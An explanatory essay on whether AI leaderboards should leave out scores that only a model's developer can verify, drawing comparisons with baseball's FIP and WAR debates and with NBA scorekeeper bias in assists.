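# Leaving unverifiable components out of AI capability and safety leaderboards

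## What a leaderboard score contains and how a part of it can fail verification

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their test results. Developers quote leaderboards when they release a model, buyers consult them when choosing one, and researchers and officials use them to track how fast AI is advancing. Many leaderboards give each model a single score, which often combines results that different people produced in different ways. Outsiders can confirm some of these results by re-running the test or reading the records, but only the model's developer can confirm others.

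Whoever compiles the ranking therefore has to decide which parts of the score to leave out because nobody independent can check them, and work out what would be lost by leaving them out. Omitting them can discard information about the models, reduce coverage (the share of models, abilities or risks for which the leaderboard has a usable result), and worsen developers' incentives when they decide what to publish. Compilers of baseball, basketball and hockey statistics have argued over the same choice for decades, using long runs of data.

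### From one question to a ranking

The smallest unit of a test is the item, a single question or task with a rule for marking the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model real problem reports from popular Python projects. The model writes a fix, which passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. ("Verified" means that people screened the tasks, not that anyone checked the scores.) A leaderboard lists the results. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of two SWE-bench leaderboards, describes an entry as a name, a date, a percentage of problems resolved and a web link, which gives readers little to check a result with.

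People use these words differently. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for what many people call a benchmark, and warns readers about the difference. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge."

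A composite score combines several benchmarks, usually as a weighted average, in which each result is multiplied by its weight and the products are added. The weights sum to one. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a current example. Version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index covers nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category carries 25% of the total. The weights within a category can be quite uneven. In knowledge work, a test of long office projects carries 15% and two other tests carry 5% each. The office test produces an Elo rating, a chess-style number that comes largely from head-to-head comparisons, so Artificial Analysis converts it before averaging. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between zero and one. A rating of 1,500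 becomes 0.5, which adds 7.5 points to a total out of 100.

A component is any part of such a total that a designer could remove separately, whether a category, a benchmark, or a slice of a benchmark. One factual-knowledge test in the Intelligence Index counts 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding made-up answers, and a designer could drop either part. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing every score through five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the composite, the benchmark, the split (a subcategory of its questions) and the metric. In its example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced split of one version, MATH-500. This detail matters for exclusion because doubt about one slice does not justify discarding the rest.

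A model takes a benchmark through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and attempt limits used to produce the score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks as defining the "what" of evaluation and harnesses as providing the "how". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds of harness. An evaluation harness assigns the tasks, records what happens and grades the results, while an agent harness, or scaffold, lets the model use tools and work through many steps. Testing an "agent" therefore means testing the model and its scaffold together. "Harness" without a qualifier covers both kinds.

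### Who supplies each number

Artificial Analysis runs all nine of its evaluations itself, under common conditions, so its results are independent scores, meaning scores produced by a party that did not develop the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs some benchmarks itself and publishes logs for most of them. It takes other results from official leaderboards or primary sources, names the source of each, and relies on the benchmarks' creators to have checked the submissions.

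For the newest models, the developer is often the only source of scores. A self-reported score is one that the model's developer both produced and published. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes scores for leading models as mostly self-reported, in technical reports, blog posts and the "model cards" that accompany a release, and says that independent verification arrives weeks to months later.

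Reuel and colleagues gathered results for 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of them. That organisation is often an outside one running a large leaderboard, so the figure shows how rarely anyone repeats a test but is weak evidence of how often developers test their own models. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

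### Four ways to fail verification

A component is verifiable if someone with no stake in the result can confirm it using evidence they can access. It can fail this test in four ways, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

The scorer may have recorded the result wrongly. In basketball the home team's staff keep the count, and a generous scorer can credit an assist for a pass that did little to create the basket. In AI the scorer is usually a program. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares scaffolds on a simulated airline help desk, and on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database its general-purpose scaffold trailed a purpose-built one by 13 points. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose scaffold often closed its conversations in a way that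 didn't trigger the grader, so HAL had graded only about half of that scaffold's episodes and stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing half under the benchmark's own rule, the two scaffolds tied. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database alone, so some of it is weak evidence of ability. But Liu also found 23 episodes in which the agent had made the change the task required and HAL had recorded a failure. An outsider could find these errors only because HAL publishes its run records, since the score doesn't distinguish ungraded episodes from failed ones.

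A correct record can still credit the wrong cause. A baseball pitcher gives up more runs in front of slow fielders, so some analysts prefer FIP, a rating built only from strikeouts, walks, hit batters and home runs. Attribution is the problem of deciding how much of a result belongs to the player or model and how much to its surroundings, which for AI models include the harness. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested twelve models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 harness settings, all of which an honest evaluator might choose. The settings varied the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the method of reading off an answer. The choice of setting affected the size of scores much more than it affected which model came first. The score of one model, gemma4-31b, ranged from 31% to 89%. Four models came first under at least one setting, but two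 of them accounted for 24 of the 26 first places, and the other two won once each, by one question and by three.

Selection is harder to spot because every published number may be accurate. An American football prospect can run the 40-yard dash ten times in private and send recruiters the fastest time. Recruiters learn less from that time than from a single run on a day fixed in advance, and they cannot correct for the difference unless they know about the other nine runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a similar complaint about the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. Singh and colleagues argue in the analysis it summarises that selection distorts the comparison if developers can try out or swap model variants outside the public record.

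Finally, other people may be unable to repeat a test, usually because the tester did not publish the settings. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 results for the minimum information needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length and the "temperature" that controls randomness in the model's output, and 96.5% lacked at least one item. A leaderboard that excluded all of these results would have almost nothing left to rank. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders provided 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers provided none.

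An unverified score can still be correct. Nobody doubts that Kipchoge covered the distance in that time. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic reported a score of 65% for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI later measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in test settings and did not allege misreporting, so both scores could be accurate for the conditions under which they were measured.

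Independent scores can also be wrong, as the HAL case shows, and sometimes the developer finds the fault. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After an Anthropic researcher found this and other faults, the score rose to 95%, a correction that a reader who distrusted developers on principle would have rejected. The second run also used a less restrictive scaffold, so the 53-point rise reflects both the fixes and the new scaffold.

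### Five treatments

When no independent party can confirm a component, a designer can still count it at face value. This leaves no gaps in the table, and it is reasonable where errors are small or where someone has already checked the component at an earlier stage. The designer can also reduce the component's weight in proportion to its reliability, but that requires an estimate of reliability, which is often missing.

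Exclusion gives the component zero weight in the ranking. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* leaves unverified entries out of its core analysis but flags them in an extended table. Displaying a score without counting it is common enough to be considered a separate treatment. In athletics, sprint times run with a strong tailwind appear in the results but cannot become records. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, keeps two leaderboards. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists mostly self-reported scores, with a warning that the organisation cannot vouch for their authenticity. Its official leaderboard includes only scores from ARC Prize's own process on a hidden set of tasks.

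That process is an example of the remaining treatment, an audit, in which an independent party gets enough access to confirm the result. An audit can require a lot of work from a developer. To appear on the verified board of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, an entry must run through the official system and pass a check on hidden layouts. The developer must also release the exact version of the model tested, the code, the configuration files and videos of the runs. Results submitted without the model and code go in a separate list. Audits cost money, but they are the only treatment that turns an unverifiable component into a verified one.

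### An invented leaderboard

Suppose a leaderboard weights an independent score at 0.6 and a self-reported score on a different benchmark at 0.4. It covers three models, and the developer of model C has published nothing.

| Model | Independent score (0.6) | Self-reported score (0.4) | Full score | Score with the self-report excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 78.0 | 70 |
| B | 76 | 78 | 76.8 | 76 |
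| C | 74 | none | no total | 74 |

On the full score, A leads B by 78.0 to 76.8, and C can't be ranked unless the designer adopts a rule for missing results. With the self-report excluded, the order is B, C, A. A falls from first to last, although nobody has shown that its 90 was wrong.

If the designer discounts the self-report, the size of the discount determines whether A or B leads. A stays ahead as long as the self-report carries more than a third of the weight. Halving its weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and giving the remainder to the independent score puts B ahead, 76.4 to 74.0. If an outside auditor instead re-ran the second benchmark and confirmed B's 78, A would keep its lead at the original weights with any result above 87, three points below the score it claims.

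Exclusion is the easiest option, but it has side effects that the new ranking does not show. If the second benchmark measures an ability that the first one misses, the table no longer has any evidence that A may be good at it. C has gained a place, so the table covers more models but fewer abilities. A's developer can no longer climb the table by inflating a number, but B's developer gets no credit for its 78, which may have been honest. This leaderboard gives neither company a reason to publish the result next time.

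## Pitching statistics that ignore balls in play

Baseball analysts have spent more than two decades trying to separate a pitcher's contribution from that of the pitcher's teammates. The number of runs scored while a pitcher was in the game is easy to look up, but no one can confirm how many were the pitcher's fault, because eight teammates were also trying to prevent them. The pitching statistic FIP deals with this by leaving out most of what happens after the batter hits the ball, and one of the two best-known player rankings in baseball relies on it.

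### What goes into a run

Fielders have little effect on strikeouts, walks (four pitches outside the strike zone send the batter to first base), batters hit by a pitch, or home runs, which nearly always land beyond their reach. Otherwise the ball is in play, and the fielders either turn it into an out or let the batter reach base. Three outs end an inning. The traditional rating for pitchers, the earned run average (ERA), is the number of runs they allow per nine innings, excluding runs the official scorer attributes to fielding errors.

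That allowance covers only part of the fielders' influence, since a scorer doesn't normally charge an error to an infielder who is too slow to reach a ground ball. Dave Cameron, then managing editor of the statistics site FanGraphs, wrote in the site's *Why Our Pitcher WAR Uses FIP* (2010) that whether a ball in play becomes a hit depends on the pitch, the swing, the fielding, the ballpark and sometimes the weather.

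Luck also affects the order of events. In FanGraphs' *On Context, or Evaluating Hitters and Pitchers Differently*, Cameron later imagined an inning of two singles, a home run and three fly outs. The pitcher allows three runs if the singles come first, but only one or perhaps two if the home run does, even though the six batters did the same things.

### McCracken's discovery and Tippett's correction

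Voros McCracken's *Pitching and Defense* proposed a way to separate pitching from fielding. Baseball Prospectus first published it on 23 January 2001, according to the reprint in its *The BP Wayback Machine*. McCracken classed walks, strikeouts, hit batters and home runs as defence-independent, and hits, runs, wins, losses and innings as defence-dependent. Innings depend on defence because fielders make many of the outs that end them.

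McCracken then recalculated each pitcher's season statistics. He kept the pitcher's own rates for everything on the first list, with small ballpark corrections, and used the league-average rate for everything else. This changed Dave Burba's 2000 season from 199 hits in 191 innings to 185 hits in 195 innings, and lowered his ERA from 4.48 to 4.13.

McCracken had left out so much of the record that he expected the rebuilt ERAs to be close together, but they ran from about 2.40 to about 7.00, nearly as wide a range as the real ones. So he looked directly at the hit rate on balls in play, which analysts now call BABIP (batting average on balls in play). It is hits other than home runs, divided by balls in play.

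Pitchers who did well on this rate one year often did badly the next. Greg Maddux had one of the best rates in baseball in 1998, one of the worst in 1999 and one of the better ones in 2000. The rate of a pitcher's teammates predicted his own rate better than his past record did. McCracken also matched pitchers who were alike in every other respect but had allowed very different numbers of hits. The following year the high-hit group had a rate of .292 and the low-hit group .291, with identical ERAs. He concluded that there was "little if any difference among major-league pitchers" in the ability to prevent hits on balls in play. He offered several possible reasons without settling on one, including that the skill may have a ceiling and that nobody reaches the major leagues without being close to it.

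Tom Tippett designed a baseball simulation game, and his customers asked whether it should change to reflect McCracken's claim. McCracken seemed to have worked mostly from two seasons, so Tippett (2003), in *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play*, went back to 1913 and studied 29,973 seasons by 6,004 pitchers. If McCracken was right, a pitcher's career rate of hits on balls in play should differ from his teammates' only by chance, because they shared a ballpark and fielders.

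Pitchers' rates of hits allowed on balls in play often differed from their teammates' by much more than chance would explain. Charlie Hough, who threw the knuckleball, a slow and erratic pitch, allowed 299 fewer hits on 11,586 balls in play than he would have at his teammates' rate. By chance alone, that difference would be within 116 hits 99% of the time. Of the 351 pitchers with at least 6,000 balls in play, more than 12% had results outside their own 99% range, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

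Tippett's year-to-year figures nevertheless support a good part of McCracken's case. He took 7,486 pairs of consecutive seasons in which a pitcher had faced at least 400 batters, and measured how strongly results in the first season correlated with results in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean pitchers kept exactly the same relative standing, and 0 would mean the first season did not help predict the second.

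| Rate | Correlation between consecutive seasons |
|---|---|
| Strikeouts | .73 |
| Walks | .66 |
| Hit batters | .36 |
| Home runs | .29 |
| Hits on balls in play, against the league | .16 |
| Hits on balls in play, against teammates | .09 |

These results are compatible. A pitcher can have a small, lasting advantage that one season's luck hides and a long career reveals. Ignoring balls in play therefore loses little information about one season's ability and a good deal about a career like Hough's. (McCracken had by then softened his claim, accepting that small differences among pitchers exist.)

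Tippett also found evidence for something like McCracken's ceiling. Pitchers who faced fewer than 1,000 batters in their careers allowed 17 more hits per 1,000 balls in play than the league average, while those who faced more than 10,000 allowed only four fewer. Teams drop pitchers who allow too many hits on balls in play, and those who remain look similar on this measure. An excluded component can therefore look unimportant among established competitors but still matter a lot for a newcomer.

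### The formula

FIP, short for fielding independent pitching, turned McCracken's idea into something that a fan can work out from a newspaper. Baseball Prospectus' *View details for FIP* credits both Tom Tango and Clay Dreslough with conceiving it. Tango, who publishes as Tangotiger, in *Defensive Responsibility Spectrum (DRS)*, ranked events from those that are entirely the pitcher's responsibility, such as hitting a batter, to those that are entirely the fielders', such as putting out a runner between bases. Strikeouts, walks and home runs sit near the pitcher's end, and singles and ordinary outs sit further along. FIP puts a sharp cut in that gradual scale:

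FIP = (13·HR + 3·(BB + HBP) − 2·K) / IP + constant

HR stands for home runs, BB for walks, HBP for hit batters, K for strikeouts and IP for innings pitched. The constant, usually a little above 3, makes the league's average FIP equal its average ERA, so readers can interpret both on the same scale.

The multipliers are approximate run values times nine, because the result is a rate per nine innings. Dividing 13 and 3 by nine gives 1.44 runs for a home run and a third of a run for a walk, close to the values of 1.4 and a third that Tippett took from Pete Palmer's work. The strikeout's two-ninths of a run measures how much better a strikeout is for the pitcher than an average ball in play.

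With a constant of 3.2, a pitcher with 180 innings, 200 strikeouts, 45 walks, 5 hit batters and 20 home runs has a FIP of 3.26. The home runs contribute 260, the walks and hit batters 150, and the strikeouts −400, for a total of 10. Dividing by 180 gives 0.06, which is added to the constant.

Suppose two pitchers, A and B, both have this line, but batters get hits on 27% of the balls they put in play against A and 33% against B. In 180 innings, each pitcher's team makes 540 outs. Of these, 200 are strikeouts and, ignoring double plays and outs on the bases, the other 340 come on balls in play.

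| | Pitcher A | Pitcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Balls in play | 466 | 507 |
| Outs on balls in play | 340 | 340 |
| Hits on balls in play | 126 | 167 |
| FIP | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The two pitchers have identical FIPs, but B has allowed 41 more hits. Tippett valued the roughly 300 hits that Hough prevented at 150 to 175 runs, a little over half a run each. At half a run each, B's extra hits would add about 20 runs, or one every nine innings, which is the difference between a very good pitcher and an ordinary one.

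Despite its name, FIP isn't completely independent of fielding. McCracken adjusted the innings total for the hits he had added or removed, but FIP uses innings unadjusted, as Tangotiger's *FIP* points out. Good fielders get more outs from the same batters, which increases the innings in the denominator. If better fielding cut the hit rate from 30% to 27% for a pitcher with the line above, he would finish with about 185 innings instead of 180. His FIP would hardly change, because the positive and negative terms in the numerator almost cancel. For a pitcher with 100 strikeouts and an otherwise identical line, the same improvement would lower FIP from 4.37 to 4.33. The effect is small, but it shows how a component removed from a formula's numerator can remain in its denominator.

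### Two rankings called WAR

Wins above replacement (WAR) adds up everything a player does and expresses the total as the number of extra games his team won by using him instead of a replacement, a minor-league player any team could sign cheaply. The best-known versions come from two sites, which treat pitchers differently.

FanGraphs begins with FIP, counting infield pop-ups as strikeouts because they almost never become hits. It adjusts for the pitcher's home park, compares him with the league average, and converts the difference in runs into wins, at roughly ten runs to a win. It then adds the difference between an average pitcher and a replacement, which it sets at 0.12 wins per nine innings for starters. Finally, it scales the result by innings pitched. Fielding affects how many innings a pitcher throws, so this step makes WAR depend a little more on fielding. Five extra innings on top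 of 180 raise a pitcher's WAR by just under 3%.

Baseball Reference starts with all the runs a pitcher allowed, earned or not. *Pitcher WAR Calculations and Details* explains that the site estimates how many runs an average pitcher would have allowed against the same opponents in the same parks, then corrects for the team's fielding. The correction divides the total runs the team's fielders saved that season among the pitchers in proportion to their balls in play. The site accepts most of what McCracken found, but it keeps runs allowed because it wants to measure the value of a recorded performance, "not its repeatability".

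Pitchers A and B would have the same WAR on FanGraphs. If both pitched for a team whose fielders saved 40 runs on 4,000 balls in play, Baseball Reference would correct for fielding by 4.7 runs for A and 5.1 for B. The 20-run gap between them would barely change, and A would finish about two wins ahead. If the fielders happened to play well behind A and badly behind B, the correction would not account for that difference. Cameron objected in *On Context* that spreading the team's fielding evenly requires "huge assumptions", though he also called FIP and unadjusted runs "clearly wrong", because FIP assigns the pitcher no responsibility for a hit and unadjusted runs assign him all of it.

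Late in the 2010 season, for example, the pitcher Cliff Lee had 6.6 WAR on FanGraphs, the best in the American League, and 4.2 on Baseball Reference, outside the top ten. The Ringer's *The Next Battle in the War Over WAR* (2017), by the analyst Rany Jazayerli, compared whole careers.

| Pitcher | FanGraphs | Baseball Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan Ryan | 106.7 | 83.9 | +22.8 |
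| Javier Vázquez | 53.9 | 43.3 | +10.6 |
| Tim Wakefield | 27.4 | 34.5 | −7.1 |

Wakefield was a knuckleball pitcher like Hough, and knuckleballers had six of the 35 best careers on Tippett's list. The exclusion therefore most underrates one recognisable type of pitcher, whose main strength is the component that FanGraphs leaves out. Vázquez and Wakefield allowed earned runs at the same rate after Jazayerli adjusted for their parks and eras, and Wakefield pitched 400 more innings, yet Vázquez's FanGraphs total is nearly double Wakefield's.

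Ryan's case has more to do with timing. He was less effective with runners on base, which FIP does not account for. Judging him by FIP means treating 27 seasons of that pattern as bad luck.

### Cameron's case for leaving the component out

FanGraphs had meant to change its method in 2012. Cameron explained in FanGraphs' *FDP and Pitcher WAR* that the site had developed new statistics to put the missing part back into WAR, and that he had first thought of giving pitchers half the credit for their results on balls in play. FanGraphs dropped the plan because nobody there could justify a half or any other fraction.

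One of Cameron's examples shows why the problem is harder than choosing a single fraction. Jordan Zimmermann had a 2.63 ERA that year and a 3.43 FIP, and most of the difference came from stranding runners, that is, keeping opponents who reached base from scoring. He would clearly deserve the credit if he had struck out many more batters with runners on, but his FIP improved only from 3.59 with the bases empty to 3.27 with men on base, while his hit rate on balls in play fell from .330 to .215. Much of his success at stranding runners therefore came from fewer balls in play becoming hits. A designer who settled on a fraction of credit for balls in play would still have to decide how much of the credit for stranding runners it already covered.

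FanGraphs kept WAR as it was and displayed the excluded part beside it. In FanGraphs' *New Pitcher Value Stats*, the site's creator, David Appelman, defined the new columns. RA9-Wins is a version of WAR calculated from runs allowed. BIP-Wins is the value of a pitcher's results on balls in play compared with the average. LOB-Wins, named after runners left on base, is whatever remains. The columns add up:

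RA9-Wins = WAR + BIP-Wins + LOB-Wins

A reader who thinks pitchers deserve half the credit can halve the last two columns and add them to WAR. LOB-Wins needs some care because it is a remainder, so it includes everything the other columns miss, including errors in them.

A reader, John R. Mayne, objected in the comments that relying on FIP alone is also a choice, and one that analysts know to be wrong, especially for outliers such as the relief pitcher Mariano Rivera. The objection is a good one, because FIP gives pitchers zero credit for results on balls in play, and Tippett had already shown that zero is too low for some of them. In the same comments, Tango described a weight that grows with the number of balls in play, which would have avoided a single arbitrary figure, but he doubted that readers wanted a different percentage for every pitcher.

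Cameron replied to this sort of complaint that it is at least clear what a FIP-based WAR contains. That is a strong argument for displaying the parts separately, but a weaker one for giving balls in play a weight of zero, since readers could undo a published weight of one half just as easily. Besides, most people read only the headline number. Jazayerli observed five years later that the version of WAR based on runs allowed was "rarely used", even though FanGraphs published it.

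Cameron hoped that research would soon produce a defensible way to split the credit, but neither site has changed its basic choice since. In January 2026 FanGraphs still described its main pitching WAR as FIP with infield flies added. Baseball Reference made small revisions in March 2025 and March 2026, the second because of newly recovered box scores from around 1900 and updated park factors. In July 2026 its *Major League Baseball Pitching Leaders* still described pitchers' WAR as including defensive support.

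### Exclusion as an assumption that everyone is average

FanGraphs' *The Case Against a Case Against FIP* (Ben Clemens, 2022) answers critics, who often say that FIP ignores most of a pitcher's work. In 2021, about 39% of plate appearances (turns at bat) ended in one of the events that FanGraphs counts directly. FIP accounts for the other 61% through the constant in its formula, which contains the league's average result on balls in play. Every pitcher receives that average, as in McCracken's original method.

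The same is true of any ranking that adds up component scores. In the previous section's invented leaderboard, dropping the self-reported benchmark ranks the three models as if they had all scored the same on it. How much an exclusion distorts the ranking therefore depends on how widely the competitors really differ on the missing component, and the component's share of the total is a poor guide to that difference.

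Clemens tested the assumption that a pitcher allows hits on balls in play at the league-average rate, using Brady Singer, whose .350 rate in 2021 was among the ten worst since 2015. Excluding infield flies, Singer allowed 368 balls in play and a hit rate of .359, compared with a league average of .301. The difference was 21 hits, or 3.6% of the batters he faced. By this measure, the assumption was right for 96.4% of Singer's batters, and for about two-thirds of pitchers it was right for at least 98.5%.

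The assumption is worse than these percentages suggest. At half a run each, 21 hits are worth about ten runs, or one win, which is a lot in a statistic where a regular starter is worth two wins and an All-Star five. Clemens acknowledged that the last few per cent of batters can have an outsized effect, and he calculated that effect in runs. Among pitchers with at least 100 innings in a season since 2015, the average gap between their actual results on balls in play and league-average results was 0.43 runs per nine innings, or nearly nine runs over 180 innings. Half of them had a gap below 0.35 runs per nine innings, and 7% had a gap of at least one run.

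Using ball-tracking data from 2016 to 2021, Clemens put the average effect of fielding at 0.18 runs per nine innings. Separate influences partly cancel out, so subtracting 0.18 from 0.43 does not isolate skill. If fielding is independent of the other influences, the squares of their effects add up, and fielding accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation. Most of what FIP removes as fielding is therefore luck, the ballpark, the weather and some contribution from the pitcher. In *Introducing Grid WAR*, Brill and Wyner (2023) also judged fielding's effect on starting pitchers' WAR to be small, smaller than that of the ballpark.

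FIP's defenders can reasonably reply that luck is worth removing too. But that is a different reason for excluding balls in play from removing the effect of fielding, which the statistic is named for, and whether it is a good reason depends on what the ranking is for.

### The argument over Judge and Altuve

That disagreement became public in 2017, over hitters. WAR credits a hitter with the average value of each single or home run, whatever the score was at the time. It therefore also leaves out timing, for similar reasons. Hitters don't control the situation in which they come to bat, and most analysts think that doing better in important moments is largely luck.

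Bill James, whose books in the 1970s and 1980s helped create modern baseball statistics, attacked the practice in *Judge and Altuve* (2017). Baseball Reference had José Altuve of the Houston Astros at 8.3 WAR and Aaron Judge of the New York Yankees at 8.1, which made them almost equal candidates for Most Valuable Player. James thought this was nonsense. Based on the runs each team scored and allowed, the Yankees should have won 102 games and the Astros 101. The Astros did win 101, but the Yankees won only 91, partly because they went 18–26 in games decided by one run. James considered it an error, rather than a defensible choice of method, to credit the Yankees' players with 102 wins.

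His correction makes the players' contributions add up to the real total. It cuts Judge's contribution by 11%, from 102 to 91. Judge's WAR falls by about 16%, from 8.1 to 6.8, because WAR counts only wins above the replacement level, which doesn't change. James argued that even the corrected figure was generous. In the late innings of close games, Judge batted .216 and Altuve batted .441. Judge batted .382 when the teams were at least four runs apart.

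James conceded that luck might explain much of this but denied that it mattered. He borrowed Tango's analogy of a two-dollar lottery ticket, which after the draw is worth either three million dollars or nothing, whatever it cost. He added that every statistic contains luck. A hitter can bat .270 one year and .330 the next without changing, and nobody corrects for that when handing out awards.

Cameron replied in FanGraphs' *Putting WAR in Context* that a statistic should be judged by how well it answers a particular question, and that WAR is meant to measure what a player did as an individual to help his team. He also doubted that James could find a natural point at which to stop adjusting for context. If Judge loses credit for hitting badly with runners on base, then a single should be worth more when the next batter hits a home run than when he hits into a double play. Altuve would gain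 value from having the excellent Carlos Correa bat behind him. A home run by a player whose team is losing 10–0 would be worth almost nothing. FanGraphs already published a statistic that accounts for the inning and the score. By that measure, Melky Cabrera, a slightly below-average hitter in 2017, had a better season than José Ramírez, one of the best in the league.

The weakest part of James's case is his method of dividing up the missing wins. It ranked Judge behind Eric Hosmer, whose Kansas City Royals won 80 games when their runs suggested 72. Jazayerli, who agreed with much of James's argument, found that Hosmer hit worse in important situations than in unimportant ones. Whit Merrifield and Salvador Pérez had done the timely hitting, and James's proportional split gave Hosmer some of the credit for it. Cameron had feared this sort of mistake in 2012, when he refused to guess at a division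 between pitchers and fielders. But the mistake is a reason to reject a crude division, not to stop counting real wins, because the play-by-play record shows who batted well and when.

### Ability and realised value

James and Cameron were largely measuring different things. An estimate of ability describes how well a player would do in ordinary conditions over many repetitions, and is useful for deciding whom to hire. Realised value is what the player contributed in games already played, which is what awards recognise. James himself accepted the difference and would rather have had Judge than Hosmer for the following season.

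Whether the aim is to estimate a pitcher's ability or to measure the value he realised, runs that the fielders saved or gave away should be attributed to the fielders. Luck should be removed from an estimate of ability, because it won't recur, but kept in a measure of realised value, because the runs still counted. FIP removes the effects of both fielding and luck, which makes it a sensible starting point for a forecast but a poor record of a season. Jazayerli considered FanGraphs' version of WAR far better at predicting a pitcher's future, but he preferred Baseball Reference's because he used WAR to describe the past.

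FanGraphs' own forecasters still rely on the distinction. Randy Vásquez of the San Diego Padres had an ERA of 3.84 in 2025, but according to FanGraphs' *2026 ZiPS Projections*, his underlying numbers came nowhere near supporting it. He had still prevented those runs, and an award for the 2025 season would have had to credit him for them.

Luck and ability are harder to separate in the order of events, which FIP also leaves out. Hitters bat once in nine turns, in situations their teammates have created, whereas pitchers put most of the runners on base themselves. Brill and Wyner argue that pitchers also have some control over the sequence. In 2023 Blake Snell had the highest walk rate of any pitcher since 2000 and the lowest ERA in baseball, and they suggest that he could risk walking batters because he could raise his effort when he needed a strikeout. They built a rating from the runs a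 starter allows in each game, and found that it predicted its own future values better than FanGraphs' WAR did. If they are right, FIP leaves out some ability along with the luck, and so loses information that is useful even to people who care only about next season.

In *A Discussion of WAR* (2017), Sean Forman of Baseball Reference preferred Cameron's approach for looking ahead but thought the choice between the two was mostly a matter of taste when looking back. He also thought WAR figures should carry error bars, which his site had never found the time to add. With a margin of even half a win on each figure, the 0.2-win gap between Altuve and Judge would have been too small to rank either one first.

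## Basketball and hockey statistics recorded by the home team's staff

In 1997 Alex Rucker, a scorekeeper for the Vancouver Grizzlies, credited Nick Van Exel of the visiting Los Angeles Lakers with 23 assists in one game. An assist is a pass that leads directly to a teammate's basket, and 23 was one short of the Lakers' record. Rucker told the website Deadspin in 2009 that he had handed out undeserved assists to protest how loosely people kept the league's statistics. Nobody had noticed, and the total stood.

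Lacis (2016), in *An Unnecessary Breakdown of Van Exel's Fudged 23 Assists (UPDATED)*, found a recording and watched every Lakers basket. He accepted at most 17 of the 23 assists, and two of those were doubtful. Van Exel was credited with his first assist on a play where Kobe Bryant kept the ball for six seconds and dribbled seven times before scoring. Lacis found no pass that came close to qualifying as the 23rd assist.

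Even honest scorekeepers can disagree about how to apply the assist rule. The league's manual, which Lacis quotes, allows an assist only if the player who scores shows an "immediate reaction to the basket", and it sets no limit on seconds or dribbles. Blocks also require judgement, because a defender may knock the ball loose before the opponent has started to shoot.

Each team in the National Basketball Association (NBA) hires the crew that records its home games. Rucker described a 1995 training session for scorekeepers to Tom Haberstroh for a 2024 Yahoo Sports article. The scorekeepers watched a clip of Utah Jazz star John Stockton, and most counted an assist where Rucker saw no connection between the pass and the basket. He concluded that the job included making the home team's stars look good.

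A developer that reports its own benchmark score is in much the same position, because it produces the record, makes judgement calls and benefits from a high number. In basketball, other teams' crews record the same player in half of his games. AI mostly lacks this safeguard, since each result has usually been reported by only one organisation. Van Exel's case also shows that the scorer's employer is not a safe guide to the direction of an error, since he was playing for the opposing team.

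### Generous crews and biased crews

The Van Exel game inspired *Adjusting for Scorekeeper Bias in NBA Box Scores* (van Bommel and Bornn, 2016), a statistical study of every scorekeeping crew in the league. The study distinguishes generous crews, which award assists readily to both teams, from biased crews, which award them more readily to one. Generosity has little effect on the comparison between the two teams in a game, but it distorts season rankings because the home players play half their games with that crew keeping score.

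Their first model used the 2015–16 season and looked at the share of a team's baskets that came with an assist:

assist share = average + home effect + team + opponent + crew's generosity + crew's bias (home team only)

The model included team and opponent terms because some teams pass more than others and some defences allow more passing. It explained only 28% of the variation between games, and it could not distinguish a team that passes better in its own arena from a team with a biased crew.

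The second model used cameras that log the position of every player and the ball 25 times a second. Van Bommel and Bornn collected 82,493 passes after which the receiver scored within seven seconds without passing again, 66% of which the crews had recorded as assists. For each pass, the model estimated the chance that the crew would record an assist, based on how long the receiver held the ball, how often he dribbled, how far he moved, where both players stood and how close the defenders were, as well as the passer, the teams and the crew. Any remaining difference between home and away is better evidence of bias because the model compares passes that are alike in these respects, although the cameras may miss some of what makes a pass good.

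Utah's crew gave its own team 3.4 fewer assists per game than an average crew would have, and the New Orleans crew gave its team 2.3 more. The gap of nearly six is about a quarter of the 22 assists a team averaged per game. Utah's crew was harder on the home team than on visitors, and Atlanta's was generous to both. Crews' generosity was stable, with correlations of .78 to .89 between seasons. Their bias was less stable, at .46 to .63, perhaps because the model had fewer passes to estimate it from.

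Most individual decisions were still easy to predict. The full model got 93.4% of them right, and 93.0% without information about the crew. Without the camera data, it got 65.6% right, no better than calling every pass an assist. The crews mostly agree, but their differences on a minority of passes add up over a season.

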